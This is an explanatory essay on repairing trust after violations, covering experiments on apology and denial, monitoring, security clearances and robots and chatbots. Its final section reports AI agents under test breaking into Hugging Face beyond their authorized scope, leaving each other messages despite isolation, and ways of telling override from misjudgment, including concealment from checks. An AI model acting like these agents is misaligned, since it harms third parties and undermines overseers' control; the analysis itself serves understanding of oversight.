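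Participants in the experiments were also told what type of violation they were judging. In Singapore, the newspaper article stated that Whitfield's critics and defenders agreed on whether his error would show a lack of integrity or of competence. In real disputes, people often argue about this. Someone accused of fraud may reply that she filed the wrong figure by accident, which admits the act but denies the motive. That reply could be true, and it could also be very effective, since it turns the accusation into one for which an apology works.

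The apologies were short and perhaps not very moving. In a side study with 118 students, Kim, Cooper and colleagues found that the apology seemed to accept a lot of responsibility (6.28 out of 7) but express only moderate regret (4.72). A more heartfelt apology might have done better. The researchers also tested whether Ballou's story about office politics made the denial persuasive, and found that removing it made almost no difference.

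### What should a judge reward?

The response that wins an accused person the most trust may tell a manager little about whether to hire her. But the students in the first experiment who preferred a denial to a confession of deceit weren't necessarily wrong, because the person who denied it might have been innocent, while the one who apologized had admitted her guilt. The second experiment's scores can be used to estimate roughly how likely students thought innocence was. Candidates who denied deceit scored 5.30 on integrity if the Board cleared them, 2.72 if it ruled against them, and 4.39 if there was no ruling. If students with no ruling were averaging the two possibilities, they gave the candidate about a 65 per cent chance of being innocent. The same calculation for a denied mistake gives 67 per cent.

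Whether that was too generous depends partly on how often references make false accusations, which the experiment doesn't show, and partly on how differently innocent and guilty people answer. As an example with invented figures, suppose a manager thinks the accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that 95 per cent of innocent candidates and 70 per cent of guilty ones would deny it. A denial should then raise the manager's estimate of the chance of innocence from 50 per cent to only 58 per cent.

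If managers reward denials, more guilty candidates will make them, and the few who would have admitted guilt will have less reason to confess. Once 95 per cent of guilty candidates deny, a denial is no longer evidence of innocence, and the manager should go back to a 50 per cent estimate of guilt.

Kim and colleagues recommend that managers give people more reason to be honest, either by trusting them more when they have been honest or by trusting exposed liars less. The fair comparison is between two guilty candidates who both filed a false return, one of whom also lied to her prospective employer. The students gave the candidate who lied lower hiring scores, but not lower integrity scores. A manager who has an equally low opinion of both should still prefer the one who confessed.

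This doesn't mean that the manager should give the confessed cheat a free hand with clients' taxes. The confession is some evidence that the candidate will admit to problems, but it also removes any doubt that she caused one. If the manager hires her, it makes sense to give her work that somebody else checks.

Silence is harder to interpret. If lawyers tell both innocent and guilty people to say nothing, silence isn't evidence of guilt, so after an accusation it should neither lower trust further nor raise it. Ferrin and colleagues are right that a person with good reasons for silence can suffer unfairly, but a manager who can't tell those reasons from bad ones has to rely on something other than the silence.

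The manager can get better evidence by asking for something that an innocent candidate could provide more easily than a guilty one. Ballou might ask her former client to let the firm see the return, or name a colleague who worked on it with her. Clients have a right to privacy, so this won't always be possible. But if the records show that the figure was correct, the manager no longer has to judge the denial by how sincere it sounded.

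## What repairs trust when words are not enough?

An accountant who plans to file another false return can apologize as easily as one who has reformed. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they require no sacrifice and don't commit the sender to anything. Actions can be better evidence. Some require a sacrifice that only a person who means to behave well would make, and others remove the opportunity to offend again.

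Suppose the accountant offers to pay the client's $2,000 penalty herself, and that his business earns her $1,000 a year. If she intends to stay honest, she can expect to keep him for about five years, so she gives up $2,000 to earn $5,000. If she intends to cheat again, she may expect him to find out within a year, which would leave her with $1,000 in fees and perhaps $500 from the cheating. Paying the penalty would then lose her money, so the client can take the payment as good evidence that she has reformed. (These figures are invented.)

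He would learn nothing from a payment of $200, because she would gain by making it whether or not she was honest. At $6,000, even an honest accountant would give up his business rather than pay. A cheat who is sure that nobody will catch her a second time would willingly pay the $2,000.

A second person who checks every return, by contrast, protects the client whatever she intends.

### Good conduct after a lie

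The simplest way to make up for bad conduct is to behave well for a while. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether this is enough to restore trust, and whether words add anything. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a seven-round game. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If she passed it, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

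The fictitious partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2, and $9 in every round after that. Participants learned what he had decided even when they had kept their money, so they all saw the same behavior. But he also lied to half of them. Before round 1 he promised to return $12, and before round 2 he wrote that he would "really" do it this time.

Before round 3, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology for trying to take so much, both, or neither. The table shows how often the researchers' model predicts participants would pass money in the long run (calculated here from the partner's predicted earnings), and how much they trusted him after the last round.

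| Message before round 3 | Long-run passing, no earlier lies | Long-run passing, after lies | Final trust out of 7, no earlier lies | Final trust out of 7, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 90% | 60% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 92% | 58% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

When the partner had taken everything but hadn't lied, good conduct was enough to get most participants to pass again. A promise sped this up, making them 58 percentage points more likely to pass in round 3, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by round 6. If he had lied, a promise raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 points. Among participants who received no message before round 3, those he had lied to were still 36 points less likely to pass in round 6 than those he hadn't lied to.

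Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. That is a strong claim, since participants had seen only three fair returns when they made their choice in round 6, and the long-run figures are extrapolations beyond the rounds played. The lies had also persuaded more participants to pass money in the first two rounds, so more of them lost it. Every participant met a partner who started badly, so the experiment can't show whether trust returned to the level it would have reached with a partner who was fair from the start.

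The partner's last return should have counted for more than the others. He knew the game was ending and had nothing to gain by giving back $9, so doing it was similar to turning down a safe chance to cheat. Yet the participants he had lied to still rated him below 3 out of 7 after learning about it. Perhaps they thought it was too little, too late, but one of the four questions behind the rating was about his honesty, and he had lied to them twice.

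The apology had no reliable effect on passing. It didn't include a promise, whereas Ballou's apology in the job-interview experiments did, so her promise may explain part of her apology's effect. These participants had also met the offender, and an apology may make people like someone more without making them more willing to hand over money. The comparison is a little shaky because the two groups that received only an apology took part later than the rest, and the one that hadn't heard any lies was already passing less often before the apology.

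### Penance and rules

Bottom and colleagues found that substantive amends rebuilt cooperation better than explanations alone. Dirks and colleagues studied why such actions work. In two of their four experiments, participants played a trust game against a virtual partner who at some point kept all the money the two had earned together. The other two involved a chief executive who, much like Jack Whitfield, broke a promise about his own pay.

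Penance and regulation, like apologies, could repair trust, but only to the extent that participants saw them as signs of repentance. According to *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a press release from the University of Southern California, a convincing apology sometimes did more to restore trust than preventive measures or promises of money. Participants also learned more from signs of repentance after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity.

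It makes sense that penance works through repentance, since it mainly serves as evidence of what the offender now wants. It is stranger that regulation does too, because a reviewer who catches false figures will catch them whether or not the accountant is sorry. If people trust the accountant more only when the arrangement makes her look sorry, they are paying attention to her feelings when they could be asking whether the reviewer is competent.

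People also prefer voluntary remedies to forced ones. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, used the example of Anthony Weiner, who resigned from Congress in 2011 over a sexting scandal. Kim thought the resignation wouldn't restore any trust, because Weiner clearly had no choice, but that it would have been far more effective if people had seen it as his own decision.

A voluntary remedy is better evidence about the offender, but a compulsory one may offer more protection because the offender can't drop it when people stop paying attention. Once people reward voluntary remedies, a clever offender will volunteer one shortly before a regulator would have imposed it. After News Corp's phone-hacking scandal, Kim similarly said that compensation from the company would do less good if it looked like a payoff.

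Tomlinson and colleagues studied three kinds of voluntary amends: extensive apologies, compensation and structural change. Victims could take any of them as a sign that the breach was less likely to recur. This is a sensible conclusion to draw from structural change if the change deals with the cause. Compensation makes up for the loss but does not address the cause. If the accountant filed a false figure because she was afraid of her boss, she may still be afraid of him after she has paid the penalty. The client can infer reform from the payment only if it cost her enough to deter another offense.

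Dismissing the person responsible is the most drastic way to remove the opportunity for further misconduct. In an experiment with 87 students, *Heads will roll!* (Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) described a board that responded to a chief executive's misconduct by either dismissing him or making him apologize and do penance. Both responses could affect trust in the company as well as in him. The board imposed the penance, so a remedy may not have to be wholly voluntary to help.

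Ferrin and colleagues expected that firing the executive would restore trust by persuading people he was a bad apple, unlike the leaders who stayed. People's perceptions of him as a bad apple and as repentant helped explain their trust in him, but not their trust in the company. So it isn't clear why firing him would make the company look better, or whether it should.

### After an organization fails

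Removing the person blamed for a failure should restore trust only if it also removes the cause. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argue that it seldom does when the failure is serious enough to threaten an organization's legitimacy. Nick Leeson's trading destroyed Barings Bank, but the bank's culture, strategy, managers and controls had let him do it. People at first blamed individual employees for the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, but the official investigation found unclear responsibilities, inadequate maintenance and a lack of training.

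They focus on how an employer can regain its employees' trust, and propose four stages:

1. *Immediate response.* Leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret and announce an investigation. They also act at once on any cause that they already know about and that could still hurt someone, for example by suspending staff or withdrawing a product.
2. *Diagnosis.* Investigators look for causes throughout the organization and publish what they find. If they rush they may blame the wrong people, and if they take too long rumors will fill the gap.
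3. *Reform.* The organization apologizes for what the diagnosis shows it did, offers reparations and changes whatever contributed to the failure.
4. *Evaluation.* Someone checks whether the reforms are working, and the organization corrects those that aren't.

The full apology comes late because at first nobody knows what the organization should apologize for. Gillespie and Dietz don't consider denial credible, although the Swedish students preferred Renergi's denial even after seeing the bribery footage. Employees are harder to convince, since some of them know what happened and can expose a cover-up.

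Trust repair relies on two mechanisms throughout these stages. *Distrust regulation* means constraining bad behavior with rules, monitoring and sanctions, and removing incentives that encouraged it. *Trustworthiness demonstration* means giving people positive reasons to trust, such as apologies, reparations and new commitments that the organization keeps. An accounting firm whose partners had pressed staff to misstate tax returns might bring in outside reviewers to regulate distrust and repay its clients to demonstrate trustworthiness. Neither mechanism replaces the other, because people who no longer expect harm from the firm may still not expect anything good from it.

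The reforms also have to be consistent with each other. If the firm adopts a code of ethics but still pays bonuses for large refunds, its staff will conclude that it cares more about large refunds than about the code.

Gillespie and Dietz expect demonstrations to work better after failures of ability, and constraints to work better after failures of integrity. A dishonest firm can put on a show of honesty, so they think people will be more convinced by rules that stop it from cheating. These predictions are based on theory and case studies, and the findings of Dirks and colleagues don't fit them well. If constraints restore trust by showing repentance, and repentance is less convincing after deceit, then constraints should also restore less trust after deceit. Gillespie and Dietz may still be right about what an overseer should do, because a rule can be most useful where it does little to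 improve anyone's opinion of the offender.

Publishing the diagnosis creates a similar conflict. They accept that full disclosure may lower trust at first, but they expect people to credit the organization for disclosing voluntarily. Even if trust falls, employees will have better grounds for the trust they still have.

### The trouble with watching

Suppose the client from the earlier example has caught his accountant in a lie, and now thinks there is a 31 per cent chance that she is honest. As before, an honest accountant files honest returns 99 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 80 per cent. He hires a reviewer to check every return. A dishonest accountant who knows about the reviewer files honest returns 98 per cent of the time.

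The reviewer cuts the chance that the next return is deliberately false from about 14 per cent to less than 2 per cent, even before catching anything. But an honest return is now almost equally likely from either kind of accountant, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. So the client would need nearly 300 honest returns to get back to 90 per cent confidence, compared with about 15 without the reviewer.

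He can therefore have ten years of perfect returns and still have little idea whether to let the reviewer go. An AI developer that pauses a model after an incident has even less evidence, since the model does nothing during the pause that could count in its favor.

Lloyd Strickland's experiment *Surveillance and Trust* (1958) shows how watching can perpetuate itself. Each participant supervised two workers, and Strickland arranged the task so that the participant watched one much more often than the other. Both workers produced the same amount of work. When the supervisors could later choose whom to watch, they continued to watch the same worker more closely, and they trusted him less than the other.

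The supervisors were partly right, because the worker they had mostly left alone had shown that he would work without supervision, while the other had had few chances to. But they had no evidence that the second worker was lazy. They needed to find out what he did when left alone, and watching him more prevented that. Malhotra and Murnighan, whom Schweitzer and colleagues cite, found that binding contracts could similarly hold back trust, because people credited the contract for good behavior.

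People can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into good behavior that was monitored. In the repeated trust games of *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018), trustees complied when they knew in advance that they would be monitored, and exploited the trustor when they knew they wouldn't be. The trustors took the compliance as a sign of good character, and then trusted too much when they couldn't monitor.

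Strickland's supervisors gave the watched worker too little credit, whereas these trustors gave their trustees too much, possibly because each supervisor had two workers to compare and could easily see the difference in surveillance. Someone who deals with a single trustee may just see a run of good results. Giving too much credit may be especially tempting after a breach. *New Controls and the Development of Trust* (Douthit, Garrett and Way, 2020) predicts that controls will raise trust between employees who already know each other or the task, because people tend to explain behavior by character and overlook the situation. A manager who remembers the false return, introduces a reviewer and then sees only clean returns could easily conclude that the accountant has changed.

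To find out whether she has changed, the manager must take the risk of leaving her some opportunity to cheat. He could check one return in ten, chosen at random, without telling her which. Those returns would be a fair sample of how she behaves when she is unlikely to get caught. Or he could start by ending reviews of small accounts, where a false figure would do little harm, and check those returns later.

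### Deciding who gets a clearance

The United States government faces this problem when it decides whether someone with past misconduct may see classified information. The version of its adjudicative guidelines that took effect in June 2017 covers both new applicants and current clearance holders. Officials use nine factors to evaluate the whole person.

If an analyst hid a large debt on her security questionnaire, officials would consider how serious this was, the circumstances, how recently and how often she had done such things, and how old and mature she was at the time. They would ask whether she acted voluntarily, why she did it, and whether anyone could use it to pressure her. They would also look for rehabilitation or other lasting changes in her behavior, and ask how likely she is to do it again.

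These factors overlap a good deal with the features of a cause that Tomlinson and Mayer describe. Voluntariness is close to controllability, and likelihood of recurrence is close to stability. But recurrence differs from the other factors because officials are trying to predict it, and most of the others are evidence for it. The guidelines don't weight the factors, so two officials could read the same file and disagree.

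Officials count it in the analyst's favor if she made a prompt, good-faith effort to correct the falsehood before anyone confronted her with the facts. The students did nearly the opposite with Ballou, who lost more of their trust by confessing to deceit than by denying it. The officials' rule is better because an early confession is good evidence of reform. A person who plans to keep hiding things has little reason to confess before anyone suspects her. Ballou's confession was weaker evidence because it came only after the recruiter had brought up the false return.

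Officials can also grant a clearance on conditions, such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. These conditions limit the damage the analyst could do, but they raise the same problem the client had with his reviewer. Two years of tidy statements show that she manages her money when she knows somebody will check, but not whether she would do so otherwise.

If officials still have doubts about giving someone a security clearance, they must resolve them in favor of national security. This is hard on people who have changed, but a mistaken clearance can do much more harm than a mistaken refusal. If it does 50 times as much harm, for example, officials should grant a clearance only when they are at least 98 per cent sure that the person will keep secrets. They should therefore refuse an analyst who they think is 90 per cent likely to do so.

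## Do people judge machines that break trust by the same rules?

In experiments, people distinguish between a robot's mistakes and its apparent choices, much as they do with other people. They do this even though a robot may have no motive, unlike an accountant who files a false figure on purpose, and its designers usually chose what it says after it breaks trust. Denials have mostly worked badly for robots, and no kind of reply has restored much trust.

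### A broken promise in a game

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) adapted the job-interview experiment on apology and denial for a robot. In the study, 82 people aged 18 to 32 played a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Players earned points by shooting asteroids in ten one-minute rounds. Anyone who received a power-up could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

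Before round 3, the robot promised not to freeze the participant, but then did. It told half of the participants, "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which made the freeze look like a competence violation. It told the others, "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it look like an integrity violation. After the round, the robot either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pushed the button.

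Participants received a power-up of their own in round 4. Twelve of the 20 who had heard the robot cheer and then deny it froze its ship, compared with 6 of the 20 who heard it cheer and apologize, 6 of the 21 who heard it deny a mistake, and 3 of the 21 who heard it apologize for one. Participants earned about 58 points on average for freezing the robot and 90 for blasting the asteroids. Some said they wanted to get back at the robot for lying, but many also mentioned strategy, and a frozen opponent can't score.

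After the game, participants rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale. Trust averaged 3.54 when the robot had apologized for a mistake and 2.73 when it had denied one, a large gap of 0.89 standard deviations. When the robot had frozen them on purpose, trust averaged 2.88 after an apology and somewhat higher after a denial, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interaction between the type of violation and the robot's reply explained about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. As with trust between people, apologies worked better than denials for mistakes, but the experiment gives only weak support to the finding that denials work better for deceit.

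The robot's denials were also harder to believe than the job candidate's, because she denied something that had happened at another firm, whereas these participants had just heard the robot celebrate. Even so, they agreed more strongly that the robot had lied when it apologized for freezing them on purpose (6.50 out of 7) than when it denied doing so (5.05). The apology may simply have reminded them of the broken promise, since it included the words "I promised I wouldn't, and I did."

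The group that retaliated most did not trust the robot significantly less than the others by the end. Sebo and colleagues suggest that participants froze the robot's ship as an immediate reaction but judged the robot more calmly when they answered the questionnaire. Participants had also played seven more rounds by then, and in round 8 they had seen the robot choose the asteroid blaster when it could have frozen them again. The experiment had no group in which the robot said nothing, so it can compare the two replies but can't show that either one repaired trust.

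### Errors and choices

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compares people and machines more directly. Participants went on a mission with a human or robot partner and ran into a hazard. The partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only trust in its ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners, which is some evidence that people apply the same rules to both, at least when a machine explains itself as a person would.

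*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) also found that people treat the two types of violation differently when a robot commits them. Integrity violations reduced moral trust more, while competence violations affected trust in the robot's performance. But after both types, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whereas in the interview experiments denial was the better response to an accusation of deceit.

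*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance failures, and found compensation the most effective. Unlike an accountant who pays a client's penalty, a robot sacrifices nothing when it compensates a user, because its owner pays. Users may take compensation as a sign that the owner stands behind the robot, or they may simply like recovering what they lost.

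Much research on robots doesn't involve morality. Zhang and Lee (2025), for instance, compared how 330 Americans and 368 South Koreans responded to failures of logic, semantics and syntax. In 2022, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction) by Esterwood and Robert found no study of a robot that violated expectations of benevolence, for example by undermining one teammate to help another.

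### Mixed results and repeated failures

Their review covered 22 studies. The table shows in how many of them a reply repaired trust, had no effect or made things worse. It leaves out studies in which the result depended on something else, such as timing.

| Robot's reply | Repaired trust | Did not repair it | Damaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
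| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Esterwood and Robert think denials may fail in robot experiments because participants can see what went wrong, which is often that the robot dropped a package. The study in which denial worked used audio recordings, which leave people to imagine more of what happened, and the one in which it failed used video. If this is part of the reason, people might well believe a robot that denied something they hadn't seen.

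Most experiments involve a single failure, but people who work with a robot may see several. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports an experiment in which a robot kept making mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 participants worked with a robot that used one of four strategies to repair trust: apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored trust after three violations.

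People who hear a robot promise to do better and then see it make another mistake have good reason to discount its next promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot's broken promise lowered trust more sharply than simpler replies did. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that continued violations may leave too little time for trust to recover. The experiment therefore shows that words can't repair trust as fast as a robot's repeated failures damage it. It doesn't show whether three failures would still matter after a month of good work.

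People's general attitudes towards robots also influence how well a robot's replies to trust violations work. In *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), 100 participants experienced three violations, and this influence was strongest after the second.

A meta-analysis by the same two researchers gives the best summary of the size of these effects. It combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all of which compared a reply with no reply, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

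Explanations do much better in the meta-analysis than in the table. One reason may be that counting successes and failures treats a small benefit in a small study as no benefit. One study of explanations in the earlier review had 18 participants. The meta-analysis also pooled a different set of studies, since many experiments lack a comparison group that receives no reply.

### Two routes to a changed mind

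Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, argue that the results are mixed partly because researchers have ignored how users think about what a machine tells them. They treat trust repair as a form of persuasion and apply Petty and Cacioppo's 1980s theory of when arguments change people's minds.

According to this theory, a message can persuade by two routes. A user takes the central route when the message contains real information about the error and she has the time, ability and motivation to think it through. When the message offers little information, or she is too busy to consider it, she takes the peripheral route and accepts a friendly apology at face value.

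The route doesn't depend only on what the message says. Suppose a self-driving car swerves around a pothole and apologizes without explaining why it swerved. A passenger who is reading will either accept the apology or not. One who was watching the road may have seen the pothole and worked out the explanation herself, which is the central route.

Pak and Rovira predict that trust regained by the central route will last longer and hold up better after another failure. They expect a heavy workload to push people towards the peripheral route. Repetition should make an informative message more effective, because users have more chances to understand it, and an uninformative one less effective, because they have more chances to notice that it is empty.

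They use these ideas to reinterpret earlier experiments. In one by Lyons and colleagues, people watched videos of a robot doing something unexpected, and only an explanation with substantial detail repaired trust. The viewers had nothing else to do, so they could take in the explanation. In an online evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues, apologies and promises worked when the robot delayed them but not when it gave them immediately. The researchers measured trust at the end, so an early apology's effect may have faded by then, while the delayed apology was still recent.

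An experiment that measures trust a minute after an apology may record an effect that would be gone by the next day. But the findings on timing are disputed. Esterwood and Robert report that prompt apologies and promises worked better than delayed ones, and they appear to cite the same evacuation experiment.

The model can also be used to explain almost any result after the fact. In Kohn and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, a plain apology helped and an explanation didn't. Pak and Rovira rate that explanation as high in information, but then suggest it failed because it may have lacked substantive detail. They call their interpretations highly speculative and propose experiments that would measure trust several times and vary the workload.

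*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) borrows their categories for an experiment. A robot that went to the wrong room could explain at length that a smudge on its cameras had confused its system and that a staff member had since cleaned the lens, or it could apologize and promise that it wouldn't happen again. The paper classes the explanation as central and the apology with a promise as peripheral. It also classes denial as peripheral, although the robot's denial blamed incorrect room information, a specific cause that somebody could check.

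### Who or what let the user down?

Meywirth, Janson and Söllner (2026), in *When Trust Breaks*, reviewed 62 studies of violations in which technology played a meaningful role. They divide the process into four stages:

1. *Violation incident.* The delivery robot takes a guest's package to the wrong room.
2. *Trustor sensemaking.* The guest tries to work out what went wrong.
3. *Violator reaction.* The robot, or the hotel, responds.
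4. *Recalibrated trust outcome.* The guest decides how far to rely on the robot next time.

The same stages would apply to a dispute with an accountant. A dispute with a robot differs mainly in the second and third stages, because the guest may not know whether the robot acted with any intent, who caused the mistake, or who is really speaking when the robot apologizes.

People often behave as if machines have intentions. In the game against Echo, 20 participants felt that they had promised not to freeze the robot. Echo then broke its own promise not to freeze them, but 18 of the 20 never froze it, compared with about half of the other participants. The 20 also trusted the robot more. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may just be trusting people, who make promises easily and keep them.

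None of this proves that participants thought the robot had a mind. People can respond to a machine's social cues out of habit, just as someone can shout at a printer without thinking it is malicious. Some participants may also have blamed the programmer. Asking participants in a questionnaire how much they trust Echo doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

People show the same habit with chatbots. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew gave users false information. Either Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot presented as an expert then corrected it. Only self-correction fixed the error without hurting Drew's credibility. Participants took it as a sign of honesty and decided that incomplete information had led Drew to make a good-faith mistake. Some still trusted Drew less than they had before the error.

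That is a lot to infer from one correction. The correction shows that the chatbot can catch that error, but not how many others it misses. Some participants went to the opposite extreme and decided that Drew's earlier friendliness had been manipulative. A human friend's warmth can also look false after a betrayal, but the friend, unlike a chatbot, may have meant it.

Blame is harder to assign to a machine than to a person. Suppose the delivery robot's camera was smudged. People could blame the robot, because the camera is part of it, the hotel's staff, who should have cleaned it, or the manufacturer, which could have built the robot to stop when its camera was obscured.

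Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a machine should accept blame. In a navigation task described in *When Robots Say No*, blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting to a fault of integrity worked worst. But *WSM-Aware HRI* cites studies in which robots did better by apologizing and accepting the blame than by denying it.

The machine's appearance may explain some of the conflict. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents restored more trust by blaming themselves, and machinelike agents restored more by blaming their surroundings. If so, giving a robot a face can change which explanation works better, even when the cause of the failure is the same.

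### Can a machine be sorry?

Ashktorab and colleagues also tested which apologies people prefer from chatbots that, like ChatGPT, are based on large language models. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made one of three errors. It suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, cited an article that didn't exist, or got a reservation time wrong.

Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology just said sorry, an empathic one focused on the harm to the user, and an explanatory one described how the error happened. For the biased career advice, for example, the explanatory apology cited stereotypes in the training data. Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favored empathic ones after the biased advice and had no clear preference after the invented article.

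Participants' preferences between apologies may not match the apologies' effects on trust. Participants were also reading about somebody else's conversation, and the chatbot always fixed its error. Users might feel differently if their own chatbot apologized warmly and then cited another nonexistent article.

Ashktorab and colleagues use as a guide the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. A chatbot can easily manage some of them, such as acknowledging the facts and addressing the person it harmed, but it is doubtful whether it can manage others, such as sincere intentions, guilt and a commitment to reform. Some philosophers would say that a chatbot can't apologize, because apologizing requires beliefs and intentions. For their purposes, Ashktorab and colleagues count a chatbot's words as an apology if the same words would be one coming from a sincere person,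 or if users can easily imagine that the chatbot's words are one.

This is reasonable for a study of users' reactions. But a person's regret matters to the trustor partly because it is evidence about what the person will do next. A chatbot that apologizes to one user for stereotyped advice may give the next user the same advice, because apologizing doesn't change its training. Its apology predicts better behavior only if it is tied to a repair, as when a robot apologizes only after a technician has fixed it. It is harder to say how much a model's account of its own misconduct is worth to its overseers, because they may be relying on that account to find the cause.

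### More trust and more accurate trust

Pak and Rovira say that the purpose of trust repair is accurate calibration, or trust that matches what the system can do, rather than maximum trust. Few of the experiments measure calibration. They mostly test whether people trust the machine again, and seldom whether it has become more reliable. Researchers usually decide in advance when the robot will fail, so nothing it says can make another failure less likely.

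In an invented example, a hotel's robot delivers 80 per cent of packages to the right room. An employee can check each delivery at a cost of $1, and an unchecked mistake costs the hotel $8. Unchecked deliveries therefore cost an average of $1.60 each, so she should check them.

If she thinks the robot is 90 per cent reliable, she expects unchecked deliveries to cost only 80 cents each, so she doesn't check them. After the robot makes a mistake, her estimate falls to 80 per cent and she starts checking. If a charming apology raises her estimate to 89 per cent, she will stop again, and the hotel will lose an average of 60 cents more per delivery than if she had kept checking. A researcher who measured her trust with a questionnaire would record that the apology had repaired most of the damage.

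Repairing trust can also make it more accurate. If a technician raises the robot's reliability to 98 per cent and nobody tells the staff member, she will keep spending $1 to avoid an average loss of 16 cents. In that case she needs an explanation of the repair and should take it into account.

Detailed explanations aren't necessarily safer than apologies. The robot could blame a smudged lens when its lens was clean, and a hotel guest would have no way to check. If Pak and Rovira are right that messages people consider carefully have lasting effects, a detailed false explanation could do more harm than an empty apology. Sebo and colleagues similarly warn that if a robot denies its faults or passes off a deliberate act as a mistake, users may end up wrong about both what it can do and what it is trying to do.

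If a robot is no more reliable after its apology than before, people who are hardly moved by the apology are responding sensibly. This could help explain the small effect in the meta-analysis, which Esterwood sees as a reason to find better ways to repair trust. To test whether a reply helps users judge a machine, researchers would have to fix the robot for some participants, leave it faulty for others, and see whether the reply raised trust only where the fault was gone. Esterwood told the University of Michigan that a robot should master a new task before it tries to win back anyone's trust, or it may lose that trust for good.

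## Is an AI system's misconduct a failure of ability, of values or of its setup?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work on a task by itself. In the robot experiments, the researchers decided beforehand whether the robot would make a mistake or a choice. Nobody had scripted the break-in, so OpenAI and outside investigators had to work out afterwards why the agents did it.

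The answer affects what an overseer should do next. Clearer instructions will help a model that misunderstood its task, but not necessarily one that understood it and misbehaved anyway.

### Three readings

Suppose a company asks a model to clear out its test data, and the model deletes customer records. There are three ways to read this:

- *Misjudgment.* The model took the customer records for test data. This is the closest thing to a competence violation.
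- *Override.* The model recognized that the records were off limits and deleted them because that finished the job. This is the closest thing to an integrity violation.
- *Setup.* The developer's configuration or training invited the act. Perhaps someone had labeled the customer database "test", or the model had earned rewards in training for finishing jobs by any means that worked.

"Recognized" here means only that the model's reasoning mentioned the limit it acted against. The model need not be conscious or feel guilty.

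A failure of setup can come from a wrong label or from training, which are very different causes. A wrong label lies outside the model, and correcting it removes the problem. Training also comes from the developer, but it leaves a tendency in the model that goes with it to the next job. For example, a model may override limits because its training rewarded it for doing so. In attribution theory, the label is an external cause and the trained tendency is an internal and probably stable one. Bad training can therefore shift the blame to the developer without making the model any safer.

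The idea of a competence violation also fits AI badly. When an accountant gets a tax return wrong, the client thinks he is less skilled than before. But a model that breaks out of a test environment has usually shown more skill than its overseers expected, and that is a reason to let it do less.

### What evidence would tell them apart?

| Evidence | Misjudgment | Override | Faulty configuration |
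|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning record | Treats the act as permitted | Notes that the act is out of bounds, then continues | Shows an impossible task, a wrong label or a false belief that the developer supplied |
| Concealment | None, because the model sees nothing to hide | Likely if the model expects a check | None |
| After the developer corrects the setup | Stops if the limit is now clear | May continue by another route | Stops |
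| After a change in incentives | Little change | Less common when cheating stops paying | Little change while the fault remains |

A model that learned to cheat in training will show the pattern in the override column. To find out whether training caused the cheating, the developer has to check whether training rewarded similar acts and whether those acts became more common as training went on.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, uses two of these kinds of evidence to rate incidents. Its June 2026 progress report rates each incident on separate scales for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope and what it did to avoid detection (METR, 2026). An incident can rate high on the first scale and low on the second, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to check has no reason to hide what it is doing. Openness alone therefore doesn't show that the agent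 meant well.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence on the agents' reasoning comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem.

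OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The others were copies of the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, but they ran with reduced safeguards.

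Misjudgment doesn't explain the attack. The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was part of their task, and found none.

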